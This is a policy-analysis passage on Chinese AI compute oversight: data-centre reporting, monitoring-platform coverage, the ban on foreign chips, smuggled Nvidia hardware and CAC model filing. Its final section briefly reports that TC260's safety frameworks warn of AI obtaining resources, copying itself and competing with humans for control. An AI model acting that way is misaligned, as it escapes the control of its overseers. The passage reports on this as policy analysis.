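The most detailed published requirements come from Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province. The interface specification for Xiamen's platform, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), requires computing centres to report daily the make, model and speed of each accelerator, and each customer's name, industry and official company code. The centres also report how much capacity each customer used, with separate figures for Chinese and Nvidia chips, and 24 hourly readings of how heavily the customer used the processors, memory and network.

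An official could use these records to calculate an upper limit on any training run a customer carries out at a site. A customer that rents 10,000 PFLOPS for 30 days, for example, can perform at most 10^19 operations per second × 2.6 million seconds = 2.6 × 10^25 operations, even if the chips run at their full nominal speed throughout. Heavy use of the processors and network around the clock would point to training, because demand for a chatbot usually rises and falls with the time of day. If several cities collected the same company codes, officials could add up what one developer was renting in all of them.

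Officials would still have to guess what the work is. Xiamen's daily reports don't cover a model's size or training data. The city also collects contract information, including a code for the type of application, and the Guangxi draft includes "task type" among its readings. Such labels might distinguish model training from film rendering, but a developer could use the same label for a harmless experiment and the most capable model in the country.

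Figures for data centre usage need careful reading. Xiamen's specification defines a centre's overall GPU usage as the share it has rented out, so a centre that has rented out half its capacity counts as 50 per cent used even if the rented chips are idle. The hourly readings for each customer are more informative, though they don't measure useful output either. Wang Yue of CAICT points out in 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) that the same hardware can yield very different amounts of effective computing, depending on how well engineers divide up the work, manage network congestion and recover from faults.

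Xiamen is only one city and lies outside the hubs. There is no public evidence that it forwards its customer records to Shenzhen or Beijing. The specification also labels every pool of chips "public", so its designers probably meant it for centres that serve outside customers.

### The missing 28 per cent

In March 2026, about 510,000 PFLOPS of China's intelligent computing capacity was not connected to the Shenzhen platform. That is roughly the combined speed of 510,000 H100s, enough for 17 clusters of 30,000 chips each.

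Some of the missing capacity is in places the platform doesn't cover, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. The eight hubs held more than 80 per cent of national capacity, or at least 1.5 million PFLOPS, while the platform had connected only 1.37 million in the entire country, so at least 130,000 PFLOPS inside the hubs must have been missing too. This capacity may belong to new data centres that had yet to connect, or to data centres outside the ten clusters, since the hubs are much bigger than the clusters within them.

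It matters more whether the missing part includes the private clusters where Chinese companies train their most advanced models. The official figures don't separate private capacity from the rest, but there are good reasons to expect gaps in their coverage of these clusters.

MIIT's interconnection programme is for "public" computing resources, which appears to mean capacity offered to other users. The ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) set a goal of linking the public resources of leading computing companies by 2026, and practically all public resources by 2028. Neither goal would include a cluster that a company keeps for its own researchers.

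Such a cluster may not need a telecoms licence either. Mondaq's *算力中心的MaaS服务合规进阶*, a legal analysis, explains that a company generally needs one only if it rents out racks, bandwidth or computing capacity, or sells cloud services. Regulators can order an unlicensed provider to suspend business, but they cannot use this power against a company that serves only itself. The analysis adds that some centres have rented out capacity without a licence while calling it testing or internal sharing, so regulators do not fully control even the commercial part of the market.

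A connected building can also contain a cluster that the platform cannot monitor. If a developer installs its own servers in rented space, the landlord knows how many racks it has let and how much electricity they use, but would normally need the tenant's cooperation to get readings from the chips. Owners of smuggled accelerators have a further reason to withhold details, since a leak could help American investigators find their suppliers.

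On the other hand, the platform could hardly have reached 72 per cent without including some private capacity. The largest tenant in China's data centres leases about a fifth of national capacity, according to the SemiAnalysis count. The 28 per cent that the platform misses could include all of that company's capacity, but probably not that of all the big internet companies combined. MIIT's demand for data from key computing enterprises may give Beijing a fuller view by the end of 2026, if it covers the chips those enterprises use themselves.

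The platform must also connect new capacity as it is built, or its coverage will fall. National capacity reached 2.185 million PFLOPS in June, so coverage would have dropped to 63 per cent if nothing had been connected after March. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) still put the figure at about 70 per cent in August. If that figure was current, the platform had added about 160,000 PFLOPS since March, but unconnected capacity had grown to about 650,000 PFLOPS. The newspaper may instead have rounded the older figure.

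### Monitored and schedulable capacity

The platform can monitor far more capacity than it can send work to. It monitors 1,129 facilities and can schedule 110,000 PFLOPS, according to the National Data Administration's annual report, as summarised in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The summary uses a slightly different name for the platform, but it is presumably the one in Shenzhen.

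These figures are older than the 72 per cent. The annual report covers 2025, and national capacity was 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of that year, so about 7 per cent of the total was schedulable. The schedulable share of monitored capacity at the time is unknown. CCPIT gives no capacity for the 1,129 facilities, which may include conventional data centres with few AI chips, and dividing 110,000 by the 1.37 million PFLOPS connected in March would mix two dates.

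Capacity is schedulable if the platform can assign a job to it. This requires an owner willing to accept outside work, whereas monitoring requires only data. At the end of 2025, the national platform could not schedule jobs on at least nine-tenths of China's intelligent computing capacity and could at most monitor it. China Mobile has its own scheduling platform, whose product manager told Wang and Wu that where a job runs should depend on its urgency, budget and chip requirements.

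A system that can place a customer's job on spare chips does not by itself let officials halt someone else's training run. They could ask a state telecom company to halt one, or put pressure on a private company, but they would be relying on their authority over the company rather than on the scheduling system.

Local governments may be using the word "schedulable" more loosely. Chongqing's plan for 2027 calls for 100,000 PFLOPS of schedulable capacity in that city alone, almost as much as the national platform had at the end of 2025.

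China's leaders want the platform to do more monitoring and scheduling. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called for both to be strengthened when he toured computing sites in May, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026). His reasons were economic. He wanted to make computing easier to obtain and match supply more precisely with demand. He also asked for better security across infrastructure, models, data and networks, but Xinhua's account does not connect this with monitoring. In September the State Council repeated the call for better monitoring and scheduling in a discussion of electricity supply and fibre-optic cables.

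### Two platforms, one set of operators

CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) says that attempts to join up China's computing resources have produced a patchwork of separate local networks, some organised by industry and others by region. These attempts include local government platforms, a supercomputing internet and networks run by telecom operators. MIIT's answer is a common system of identifiers and interfaces, which CAICT helped to design. Meanwhile, the National Data Administration is writing standards through TC609.

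The two systems duplicate some work, since both count capacity and measure how busy it is. There is less evidence of open rivalry. The agencies carried out the 2025 survey together, and Shanghai's data bureau and telecoms regulator recruited partners for both types of platform in a single notice. They also use the same national total. The 1.88 million PFLOPS announced in Fuzhou matches the 1,882 EFLOPS (1.882 million PFLOPS) that MIIT vice-minister Zhang Yunming had given a week earlier (陳, *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*).

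Some duplication could be useful to Beijing. An operator that sent different figures to the two systems could be caught if the agencies compared them. But two platforms would not help much with clusters that neither can monitor, and both are most useful to owners who want outside customers.

### Checking the totals

All these capacity figures come from the Chinese state, and outsiders have few ways to test them. The TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, is a poor check. 陳 relays a comparison in the *South China Morning Post* in which the official total is more than 6,000 times the capacity of China's machines in the ranking. Jack Dongarra, a Turing Award winner, attributed part of the difference to China's refusal to submit details of its most advanced machines. He added that performance figures for AI computing are usually higher than those for general-purpose computing.

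Estimates of chip supply are more useful. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. The official figure for the same date, 1.59 million PFLOPS, equals about 1.6 million H100s. The two are fairly close, given how uncertain the smuggling estimate is. Some owners may also not be reporting all their chips, which would make the official figure somewhat too low.

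The growth rate looks odder, because official capacity doubled from 788,000 PFLOPS in June 2025 to 1.59 million in December, an increase of some 800,000. Huawei's production in all of 2025 would come to only about 470,000 H100-equivalents if its chips were as fast on average as those it is making in 2026. Imports and other Chinese designers must account for some of the difference. But provincial platforms were also connecting to MIIT's system during those months, so part of the increase may be older chips that officials had not counted before.

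The regional and national figures are consistent. Inner Mongolia had 297,000 PFLOPS in May, about one-seventh of the national total, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. That implies a national total of nearly 2.1 million, between the 1.88 million reported for March and the 2.185 million for June. This comparison would reveal a carelessly invented figure, but not an error that the provinces had passed on to Beijing.

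Beijing can check computing facilities more effectively than foreign analysts can, because it can send inspectors to the sites. The Shanghai commission's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) orders energy inspections at computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks (about 2 megawatts). By comparing a site's electricity use with its reported workload, inspectors could catch an operator running many more chips than it had declared, but their assignment is to enforce limits on energy consumption.

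## The ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres

The computing hubs and monitoring platforms do not restrict which chips companies can use. But in the autumn of 2025, the Chinese government reportedly banned foreign AI chips from new data centres built with state money.

Reuters first reported the ban on 5 November 2025, citing two unnamed sources, in an article carried by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). In the preceding weeks, officials had told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only AI chips made in China. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed, or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

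The sources did not say which agency gave the order, and they were unsure whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. The CAC and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters. Without a published text, outsiders can't tell how officials measure 30 per cent, which could refer to construction, spending or installed equipment. They also don't know whether a loan from a state bank counts as state funding, or what happens to a company that disobeys.

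The order could affect many projects, because most data centres in China have received some state help with construction. Reuters reviewed government tenders and found over $100 billion in state funding for AI data centres since 2021. The order was also much stricter than an August 2025 instruction, which told data centre operators to buy at least half their chips from Chinese makers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*.

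Officials seem to have enforced the ban at least occasionally. One of the sources told Reuters that the ban had halted some projects before construction began, including one in a northwestern province where a private technology company with state funding had planned to install Nvidia chips. Stopping a project at that stage is easier than making an owner remove servers it has already paid for, and Reuters gave no example of such a removal.

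### How officials steer buyers towards Chinese chips

A government that pays for part of a data centre can withhold the money if the owner buys banned chips. This threat works best on local platform companies and start-ups that could not build without a subsidy, and works poorly on ByteDance or Alibaba. More projects would face such conditions if Beijing adopted its draft 2 trillion yuan plan, which includes an 80 per cent quota for Chinese technology. But local governments hand out many of the subsidies, and they usually want projects to go ahead.

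Officials use lists of approved products for the state's own purchases. The lists are part of Xinchuang, a long-running campaign to replace Western hardware and software in sensitive government systems. The campaign began with databases and processors for ordinary computers, and has only recently reached AI chips. China added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to the Xinchuang procurement list in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*.

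In a later, separate security review, two state evaluation centres, one for information technology security and the other for the protection of state secrets, certified AI chips for the first time on 26 May 2026. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) lists nine chips from seven makers: two each from Huawei and Alibaba, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. Tom's Hardware describes the list as a de facto catalogue for government agencies, state-owned enterprises under the central government and other Xinchuang buyers.

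Chipmakers apply for the review voluntarily. There are two application periods a year, the centres normally finish within 90 working days, and a certificate lasts three years, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列*. Assessors check whether the company that developed the chip has mastered the core technology, whether the chip is secure, and whether the company can keep making, supplying and repairing it. A brokerage quoted in 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片納入陸認證體系* expects Xinchuang buyers to use the results as authoritative guidance when choosing AI chips.

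Cambricon, one of China's leading chipmakers, was on the December list but not among the nine, which leaves state buyers with two inconsistent lists. Companies can choose whether to submit a product, so its absence doesn't mean its chips failed. It is unclear whether the certificates matter to a private company that has only accepted a subsidy. None of the reports on the November 2025 order says that funded projects must choose from either list.

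Private buyers without state funding fall outside these rules, so officials have instructed them informally. In September 2025 the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a card made for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders, according to the Financial Times (relayed in Tom's Hardware, *China bans its biggest tech companies from acquiring Nvidia chips, says report*). In January 2026 officials told some companies to buy H200s only when "necessary", without defining the word, according to The Information (relayed in The Decoder, *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases*, 2026). The Decoder article gives university research labs as an example of an acceptable buyer.

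### Three billion dollars of Nvidia-based projects

A year after reporting the ban, Reuters published an investigation that gives some idea of how well the ban has worked. Its journalists examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. They identified projects and equipment deals worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that relied on Nvidia chips subject to American export restrictions. In the article, which NDTV carried as *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns*, Reuters warns that the total combines plans, signed contracts and finished installations. The total also includes buildings and power systems, so it does not measure spending on chips.

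Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* gives details of the main projects.

| Location | Reported value | Nvidia hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xianyou county, Fujian | 6.2 billion yuan | H100 | Plan, seeking commercial partners |
| Shaanxi | 3 billion yuan | H100 and H200 | Subsidiary of state-owned Sinomach has a related contract |
| Jilin | 2.26 billion yuan | H100, alongside Chinese chips | Plan, in a government prospectus from April 2026 |
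| Inner Mongolia | 1.5 billion yuan | 625 H200 servers | Plan, with construction of two buildings reportedly under way in June 2026 |
| Gansu | 1.16 billion yuan | About 3,072 H100s and H200s | Construction contract awarded in July 2026 |
| Wuxi, Jiangsu | Not reported | H800 | Working cluster, announced in March 2025 |
| Fujian, a venture of the listed company Damingcheng | 759 million yuan (service contract) | H800 | Cluster built, but the contract ended early |

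The five projects at the top of the table add up to 14.1 billion yuan, about three-fifths of the Reuters total. The Xianyou project alone would account for more than a quarter, and it is the least certain. The county is still looking for partners and has not shown that it can pay for the building, let alone obtain thousands of H100s.

The Gansu project is further along. A local company awarded the construction contract eight months after Reuters reported the ban, and the tender documents named the H100 and H200. A subsidiary of Shaanxi Construction Engineering, a state-owned company, led the winning consortium. This doesn't show that the project is state-funded, because the builder is being paid for its work. The documents also don't show whether the processors arrived. Even with them, the centre would be far smaller than the sites that train leading models.

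The chips in Wuxi are certainly in place, because the municipal government announced that the cluster was operating. That announcement came eight months before the ban, which applied to new and unfinished projects. The H800 is a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules, and it could be imported legally until Washington tightened those rules. The Wuxi cluster may therefore have broken neither country's rules.

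The Jilin prospectus is harder to reconcile with the ban. It is a government document from April 2026 that openly proposes combining H100s with Chinese chips, five months after officials had supposedly told state-funded projects to use only Chinese chips. The developer expects bank loans to cover about 80 per cent of the cost. Whether the project violates the ban depends on where the rest of the money comes from, whether the loans count as state funding and whether the ban applies in Jilin.

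Market figures are also inconclusive. Nvidia says its share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, while the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still had 34 per cent of AI accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026. Reuters points out that the two figures measure different things. IDC may be counting the weaker cards that Nvidia can still sell legally, as well as chips that reached China through other companies.

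### Smuggled chips that Chinese institutions knew about

Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, so the size of the black market mostly reflects how well Washington enforces its own rules. However, the 2025 ban also shuts out restricted models available through grey-market channels, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). Smuggled chips found in projects covered by the ban are therefore evidence about Beijing's enforcement.

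The black market is large. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) says that the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The customers may include leading developers. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information reported that DeepSeek had used chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper, which smugglers had taken out of data centres abroad. That report relies on unnamed sources, and even if it is true, a private company without state funding would not have broken China's ban on foreign chips.

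*Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* (Liu, The Information, 22 October 2026) reported that Lava, an Israeli security firm, had found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. The B300 is one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and American rules bar its sale to China. Lava had searched for copies of an Nvidia monitoring tool that data centre operators had left open to the internet. The tool disclosed each chip's exact model and identifier without requiring a password.

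Lava was more cautious than Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which places the chips in the company's own server racks. Lava's post does not name China Telecom and says the finding doesn't establish an export violation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava located the chips by their internet addresses, but a proxy or VPN can make hardware in another country appear to be in China. Even if the chips are in China, they may belong to one of China Telecom's customers, since the company provides internet connections and data centre space. The 32 chips would fill only four ordinary AI servers.

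Nvidia replied that diversion in recent court cases was negligible, at less than half of one per cent. It did not deny the finding. Epoch AI's count of alleged diversions, which also relies partly on court documents, equals roughly a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or produced itself by the end of 2025. Both figures can be right if Nvidia is comparing the smuggled chips to its worldwide sales, but only Epoch's comparison indicates how important the chips are to China.

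Stronger evidence comes from a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes loan documents, found by Bloomberg, in which companies at the site listed their Nvidia hardware. Shanghai Shuoyao put up a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a 96 million yuan bank loan, and the documents reached Chinese regulators in November 2026. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a Blackwell server when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm wholly owned by a Shanghai government agency.

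These companies described the hardware themselves, and Bloomberg matched the rack's serial number to a model in the manufacturer's warranty database. The filings show that a government-owned lender was financing a company that had restricted Nvidia hardware around the time of the ban. It is unclear whether such a loan counts as state funding, or whether the project was far enough along for officials to have approved its chips case by case.

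Tax officials have received similar information. *China AI Firm Discloses $92 Million of Banned Nvidia Chip Servers* (Lin and Hawkins 2026, Bloomberg) covers Sharetronic, a company that sells and rents out AI servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, invoice records from the State Taxation Administration show that Sharetronic sold about 300 servers with restricted chips to a subsidiary in Shenzhen.

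Customs declarations are less reliable. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia, described as "storage chassis". Each unit cost $264,108, far too much for the housing of a storage server but about right for a server full of Hopper chips. The form used the product code for computing servers, so an attentive customs officer could have noticed that it didn't match the description.

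Some owners of restricted chips evidently declare them to Chinese lenders and tax officials, despite the risk of a leak. The information is scattered across several institutions, and there is no sign that anyone has combined it into a list.

State institutions have also bought restricted chips through ordinary tenders. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit trade, lists a contract to supply four Nvidia A100s to CAICT, the institute behind MIIT's monitoring platform. The supplier belongs to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology conglomerate, and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Mint reports that Shenzhen University awarded a contract for three H100s in September 2026 and that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s the following month. These are small purchases for offices and laboratories rather than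 data centres, so they probably fall outside the ban. Still, they suggest that officials have not tried to remove Nvidia chips from every state institution.

### Why projects still specify Nvidia chips

Many of the projects in the Reuters investigation may never be built. In July 2025 Bloomberg found that local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai had approved 39 data centres in the last quarter of 2024, with plans for about 115,000 H100s and H200s. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 were under construction or had won contracts for computing services, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. A prospectus takes little effort to write, and one that lists H100s may attract investors more than one that lists Chinese chips with less familiar software.

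Officials knew what those developers wanted to buy. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, the developers named the chips in their permit documents, and local authorities approved the projects. This was about a year before the ban, so the approvals broke no known Chinese rule. People familiar with the black market told Bloomberg at the time that they doubted any network could smuggle 100,000 advanced processors. Epoch's later estimate of the total smuggled is several times higher, which makes that doubt seem less justified, though those chips were spread among many buyers.

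The shortage of Chinese chips gives developers a more practical reason to specify Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts the supply of AI chips in 2026 at no more than 3.5 million, including about a million made overseas, and demand at well above 5 million. The makers certified in May 2026 all compete for production slots at SMIC, China's leading foundry, which was already using more than 93 per cent of its capacity in 2025. If officials enforced the ban strictly, some new data centres would have to wait for chips or open half empty.

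Yet Nvidia chips are still hard to get. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Only a buyer with an urgent need or generous funding would pay nearly five times the normal price, so a county government that puts H100s in a brochure may never order any. Richer companies continue to rely on foreign hardware. In a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey, Chinese technology executives said they spent 30 per cent of their accelerator budgets on Chinese chips and expected to spend 46 per cent over the following year, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. Even after a year of official pressure, they planned to spend more than half on foreign chips.

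Some of the Nvidia hardware may be there with official permission. The ban let officials exempt advanced projects, and the H200 guidance allowed necessary purchases. Permission would explain why a government-owned lender financed restricted servers in Shanghai. Exceptions would also suit a government that wants to help Chinese chipmakers without crippling the country's AI developers. But this explanation is hard to test. Neither the rule nor the exceptions are public, so an outsider can't distinguish a permitted project from one that officials have overlooked.

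Weak enforcement is most plausible in Jilin and Gansu. The projects there both appeared well after the ban, and Reuters found documents for both that named the chips. If state money is involved and the order applies there, officials either failed to check or decided not to act. Local governments may not have known the exact terms of the order, which was unpublished. But Reuters has not shown that either project received state funding, or that any chips arrived.

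None of the projects that Reuters named is therefore a proven breach of the ban. Local promotion probably explains much of the $3 billion, since the biggest named project is still looking for partners. It doesn't explain the working hardware, but some of that was installed before the ban or may have had permission. The ban may still have deterred other developers, whom an investigation of projects that specify Nvidia chips would miss. The Gansu centre would be better evidence than promotional documents if someone could establish who paid for it and which chips it contains.

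### From buying chips to supervising their use

A rule about buying chips is much easier to check than a rule about using them. A purchase leaves a contract, an invoice and hardware with a serial number, so an inspector can still tell years later whether a server contains Nvidia or Huawei chips. The work those chips do can change from hour to hour, and an inspector who arrives afterwards will learn little about it unless someone has kept records. Even perfect compliance with the ban would therefore not show that Beijing can supervise training runs. Widespread violations would suggest that it cannot, because officials who fail to keep banned chips out of data centres are unlikely to be able to control how chips are used there.

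To enforce the ban, officials have to know who owns a data centre, how many accelerators it has and who made them. They would need the same inventory to supervise training, and some local governments, including those of Shanghai and Xiamen, already collect parts of it. But the ban requires nothing more once a data centre has permitted chips. A data centre that uses only Huawei accelerators complies whether its customer is translating shopping websites or training a model that can find weaknesses in banking software.

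The reasons given for the ban are industrial policy and national security. Reuters described it as part of China's effort to remove foreign technology from critical infrastructure and become self-sufficient in AI chips. The security review has similar aims, since its assessors want products that Chinese buyers can trust and keep buying. Neither measure is meant to prevent accidents with advanced models.

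Replacing Nvidia with Chinese suppliers could eventually make AI compute easier to supervise. The certified chips come from only seven companies, all subject to Chinese law, so officials could demand their sales records. The evaluation centres could also require chips to have a built-in reporting function to be certified, although the published descriptions of the review don't mention one. While Chinese chips remain scarce, the government could punish an uncooperative developer by telling Huawei and the other suppliers not to sell to it. The black market would weaken that threat, because a developer with enough money could buy smuggled Nvidia servers instead.

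## Algorithm and generative AI filing

Rules about chips don't cover the models that run on them. Chinese developers answer for their models mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which keeps one register of algorithms and another of generative AI services. Being listed in the second is the nearest thing China has to a licence for an AI model. That register contained 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

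The algorithm register dates from March 2022, when rules took effect for recommendation algorithms, the programs that decide, for example, which video a user sees next. Rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, followed in August 2023. Both sets of rules require filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means anything that could spread ideas or help people organise. Chatbots open to the public almost always meet this definition.

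### One chatbot, two filings

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot.

The algorithm filing is mostly paperwork. Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules, the company has ten working days from the start of the service to file online. It gives its name, the form of the service, the field of use and the type of algorithm, and attaches a self-assessment report and a description for publication. If the papers are complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a filing number.

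The generative AI filing is more demanding, and the company must complete it before launch. The Interim Measures only call for a "security assessment" and leave the details to a technical standard. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version in February 2024 and turned it into a national standard in 2025.

The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. A third bank checks that it doesn't refuse too many harmless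 questions. The developer also samples its training data for illegal material.

A company first tests its own model or hires an outside assessor. It then applies to the provincial internet regulator, whose officials can question the model themselves before they pass the case to the CAC in Beijing. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported on an AI company in Hangzhou, which falls under Zhejiang's regulator. An employee said officials had sat in the company's conference room to carry out the audit. The company failed the first time and was given no clear explanation. It asked its competitors what they had done, and passed after several months.

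Approval allows the company to offer the chatbot to the public in China. The company must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product page. If another company builds an app that simply calls the approved model, that company only has to register the app with its local regulator.

Foreign companies have to file as well. The CAC announced in July 2026 that seven AI services for phones had been filed, including Apple Intelligence and services from Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi, according to Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*.

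### Training falls outside the rules

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Hangzhou company could therefore train its model with 10^26 FLOP, let its own engineers use it for a year, and sell access to it only in Singapore, all without filing anything under the Measures.

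Anyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model as a public chatbot in China has to file, but it is less clear that uploading the weights is itself a "service". The large Chinese developers usually offer a chatbot too, so they file anyway, but for the chatbot rather than the weights.

In August 2025, MIIT and other departments proposed a rule that would apply directly to research. AI projects would undergo ethics reviews, with a second review by outside experts for a short list of activities. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of the year by lawyers, the list includes research on systems that merge humans and machines, systems that can steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making. Officials would choose projects for the second review by subject, and a large general-purpose training run might not match any of these descriptions.

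The published rules don't require providers to report on their hardware. The items listed in Article 24 don't include chips, training compute or the location of the data centre. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, amount and labelling of its training data and how its algorithm works. The provider must also give officials "necessary" technical support, which an inspector could perhaps interpret broadly enough to include server records.

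The application form may require slightly more information than the rules do. Companies get the form from their provincial regulator, and Chinese compliance consultants describe a section on how the developer built the model, apparently with an entry for training compute. The CAC did not publish the form with the Measures, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has to give the number and type of its chips or only state whether it owned or rented them. Either way, the company would be describing a training run that had already finished.

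Even so, officials could combine such an entry with customer records like those Xiamen collects to check a developer's account of its training against the capacity it had rented. There is no public evidence that the CAC receives readings from any of the monitoring platforms.

### How many services have filed

The CAC now announces new filings every two months. The table's CAC totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for 2025, Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) for June, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) for August. The figures for December 2024, February and April are sums based on the additions reported by MLex and by Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

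| End of | Services filed with the CAC | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Local registrations have grown even faster, with 224 in September and October alone. This is probably because calling an approved model is much cheaper than training one.

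These figures count filed services, not models or companies, as ABC Color points out. A company can file several services, and many are small or specialised. The register is therefore a good list of what the public can use, but it is a poor guide to who is training the most powerful systems. Beijing had more than 200 filed services in January, about 30 per cent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

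Based on these totals, the CAC accepted about two services a day in September and October, including weekends, and it must also have spent time on others that failed. At that rate, officials can hardly study each model in depth.

### Enforcement

Under the 2022 rules, a company that fails to file its algorithm faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and only if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The maximum, about $14,000, is trivial for a company the size of ByteDance. But officials can also suspend a service under the Interim Measures, and losing its chatbot while competitors kept theirs would harm a company much more.

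Most enforcement comes in campaigns. In 2025 the CAC ran one against the misuse of AI, and its first phase targeted unfiled models, tutorials for banned products and weak safety controls at companies. In Shanghai, the local regulator had 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Pinduoduo, search for unfiled products and for tools that clone faces or voices without permission. By June 2025 the platforms had removed or blocked more than 820,000 items, acted against 1,400 accounts and taken down 2,700 AI agents, according to Mondaq.

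The first phase of the 2026 campaign was larger. Officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a newsletter by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The number of products is nearly nine times the 1,586 services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of June. The comparison is rough, since a "product" may be a tiny agent on someone else's platform and some offenders may have had valid filings. But it suggests that many products reach the public without filing or registering, and that the CAC finds many of them afterwards.

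Regulators focus mainly on what users see. Penalties across the country concern either content or missing filings, according to Mondaq. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai officials summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with fictional characters, because the characters had produced vulgar material. TC260's September 2025 guide to generative AI emergencies ranks incidents in four grades, and its examples of serious ones include grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks.

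All this is good evidence that the CAC can get a product off the market, but much weaker evidence that it could supervise a laboratory. A chatbot has to be visible to attract users, so officials can find it with a search engine, and the app stores and platforms will do much of the removing. These methods don't work for a training run, which has no users and needs no app store.

### What the AI Safety Governance Frameworks add

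TC260 has also published a broader document on AI risk every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. These documents cover much that the filing tests leave out, including the possibility that people lose control of an AI system.

The first version already said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Version 2.0, in September 2025, added the idea of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) also noted growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, while the focus on content remained unchanged. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance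 Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the revision partly to small open models, which had made the technology available to many more people, and to the arrival of agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

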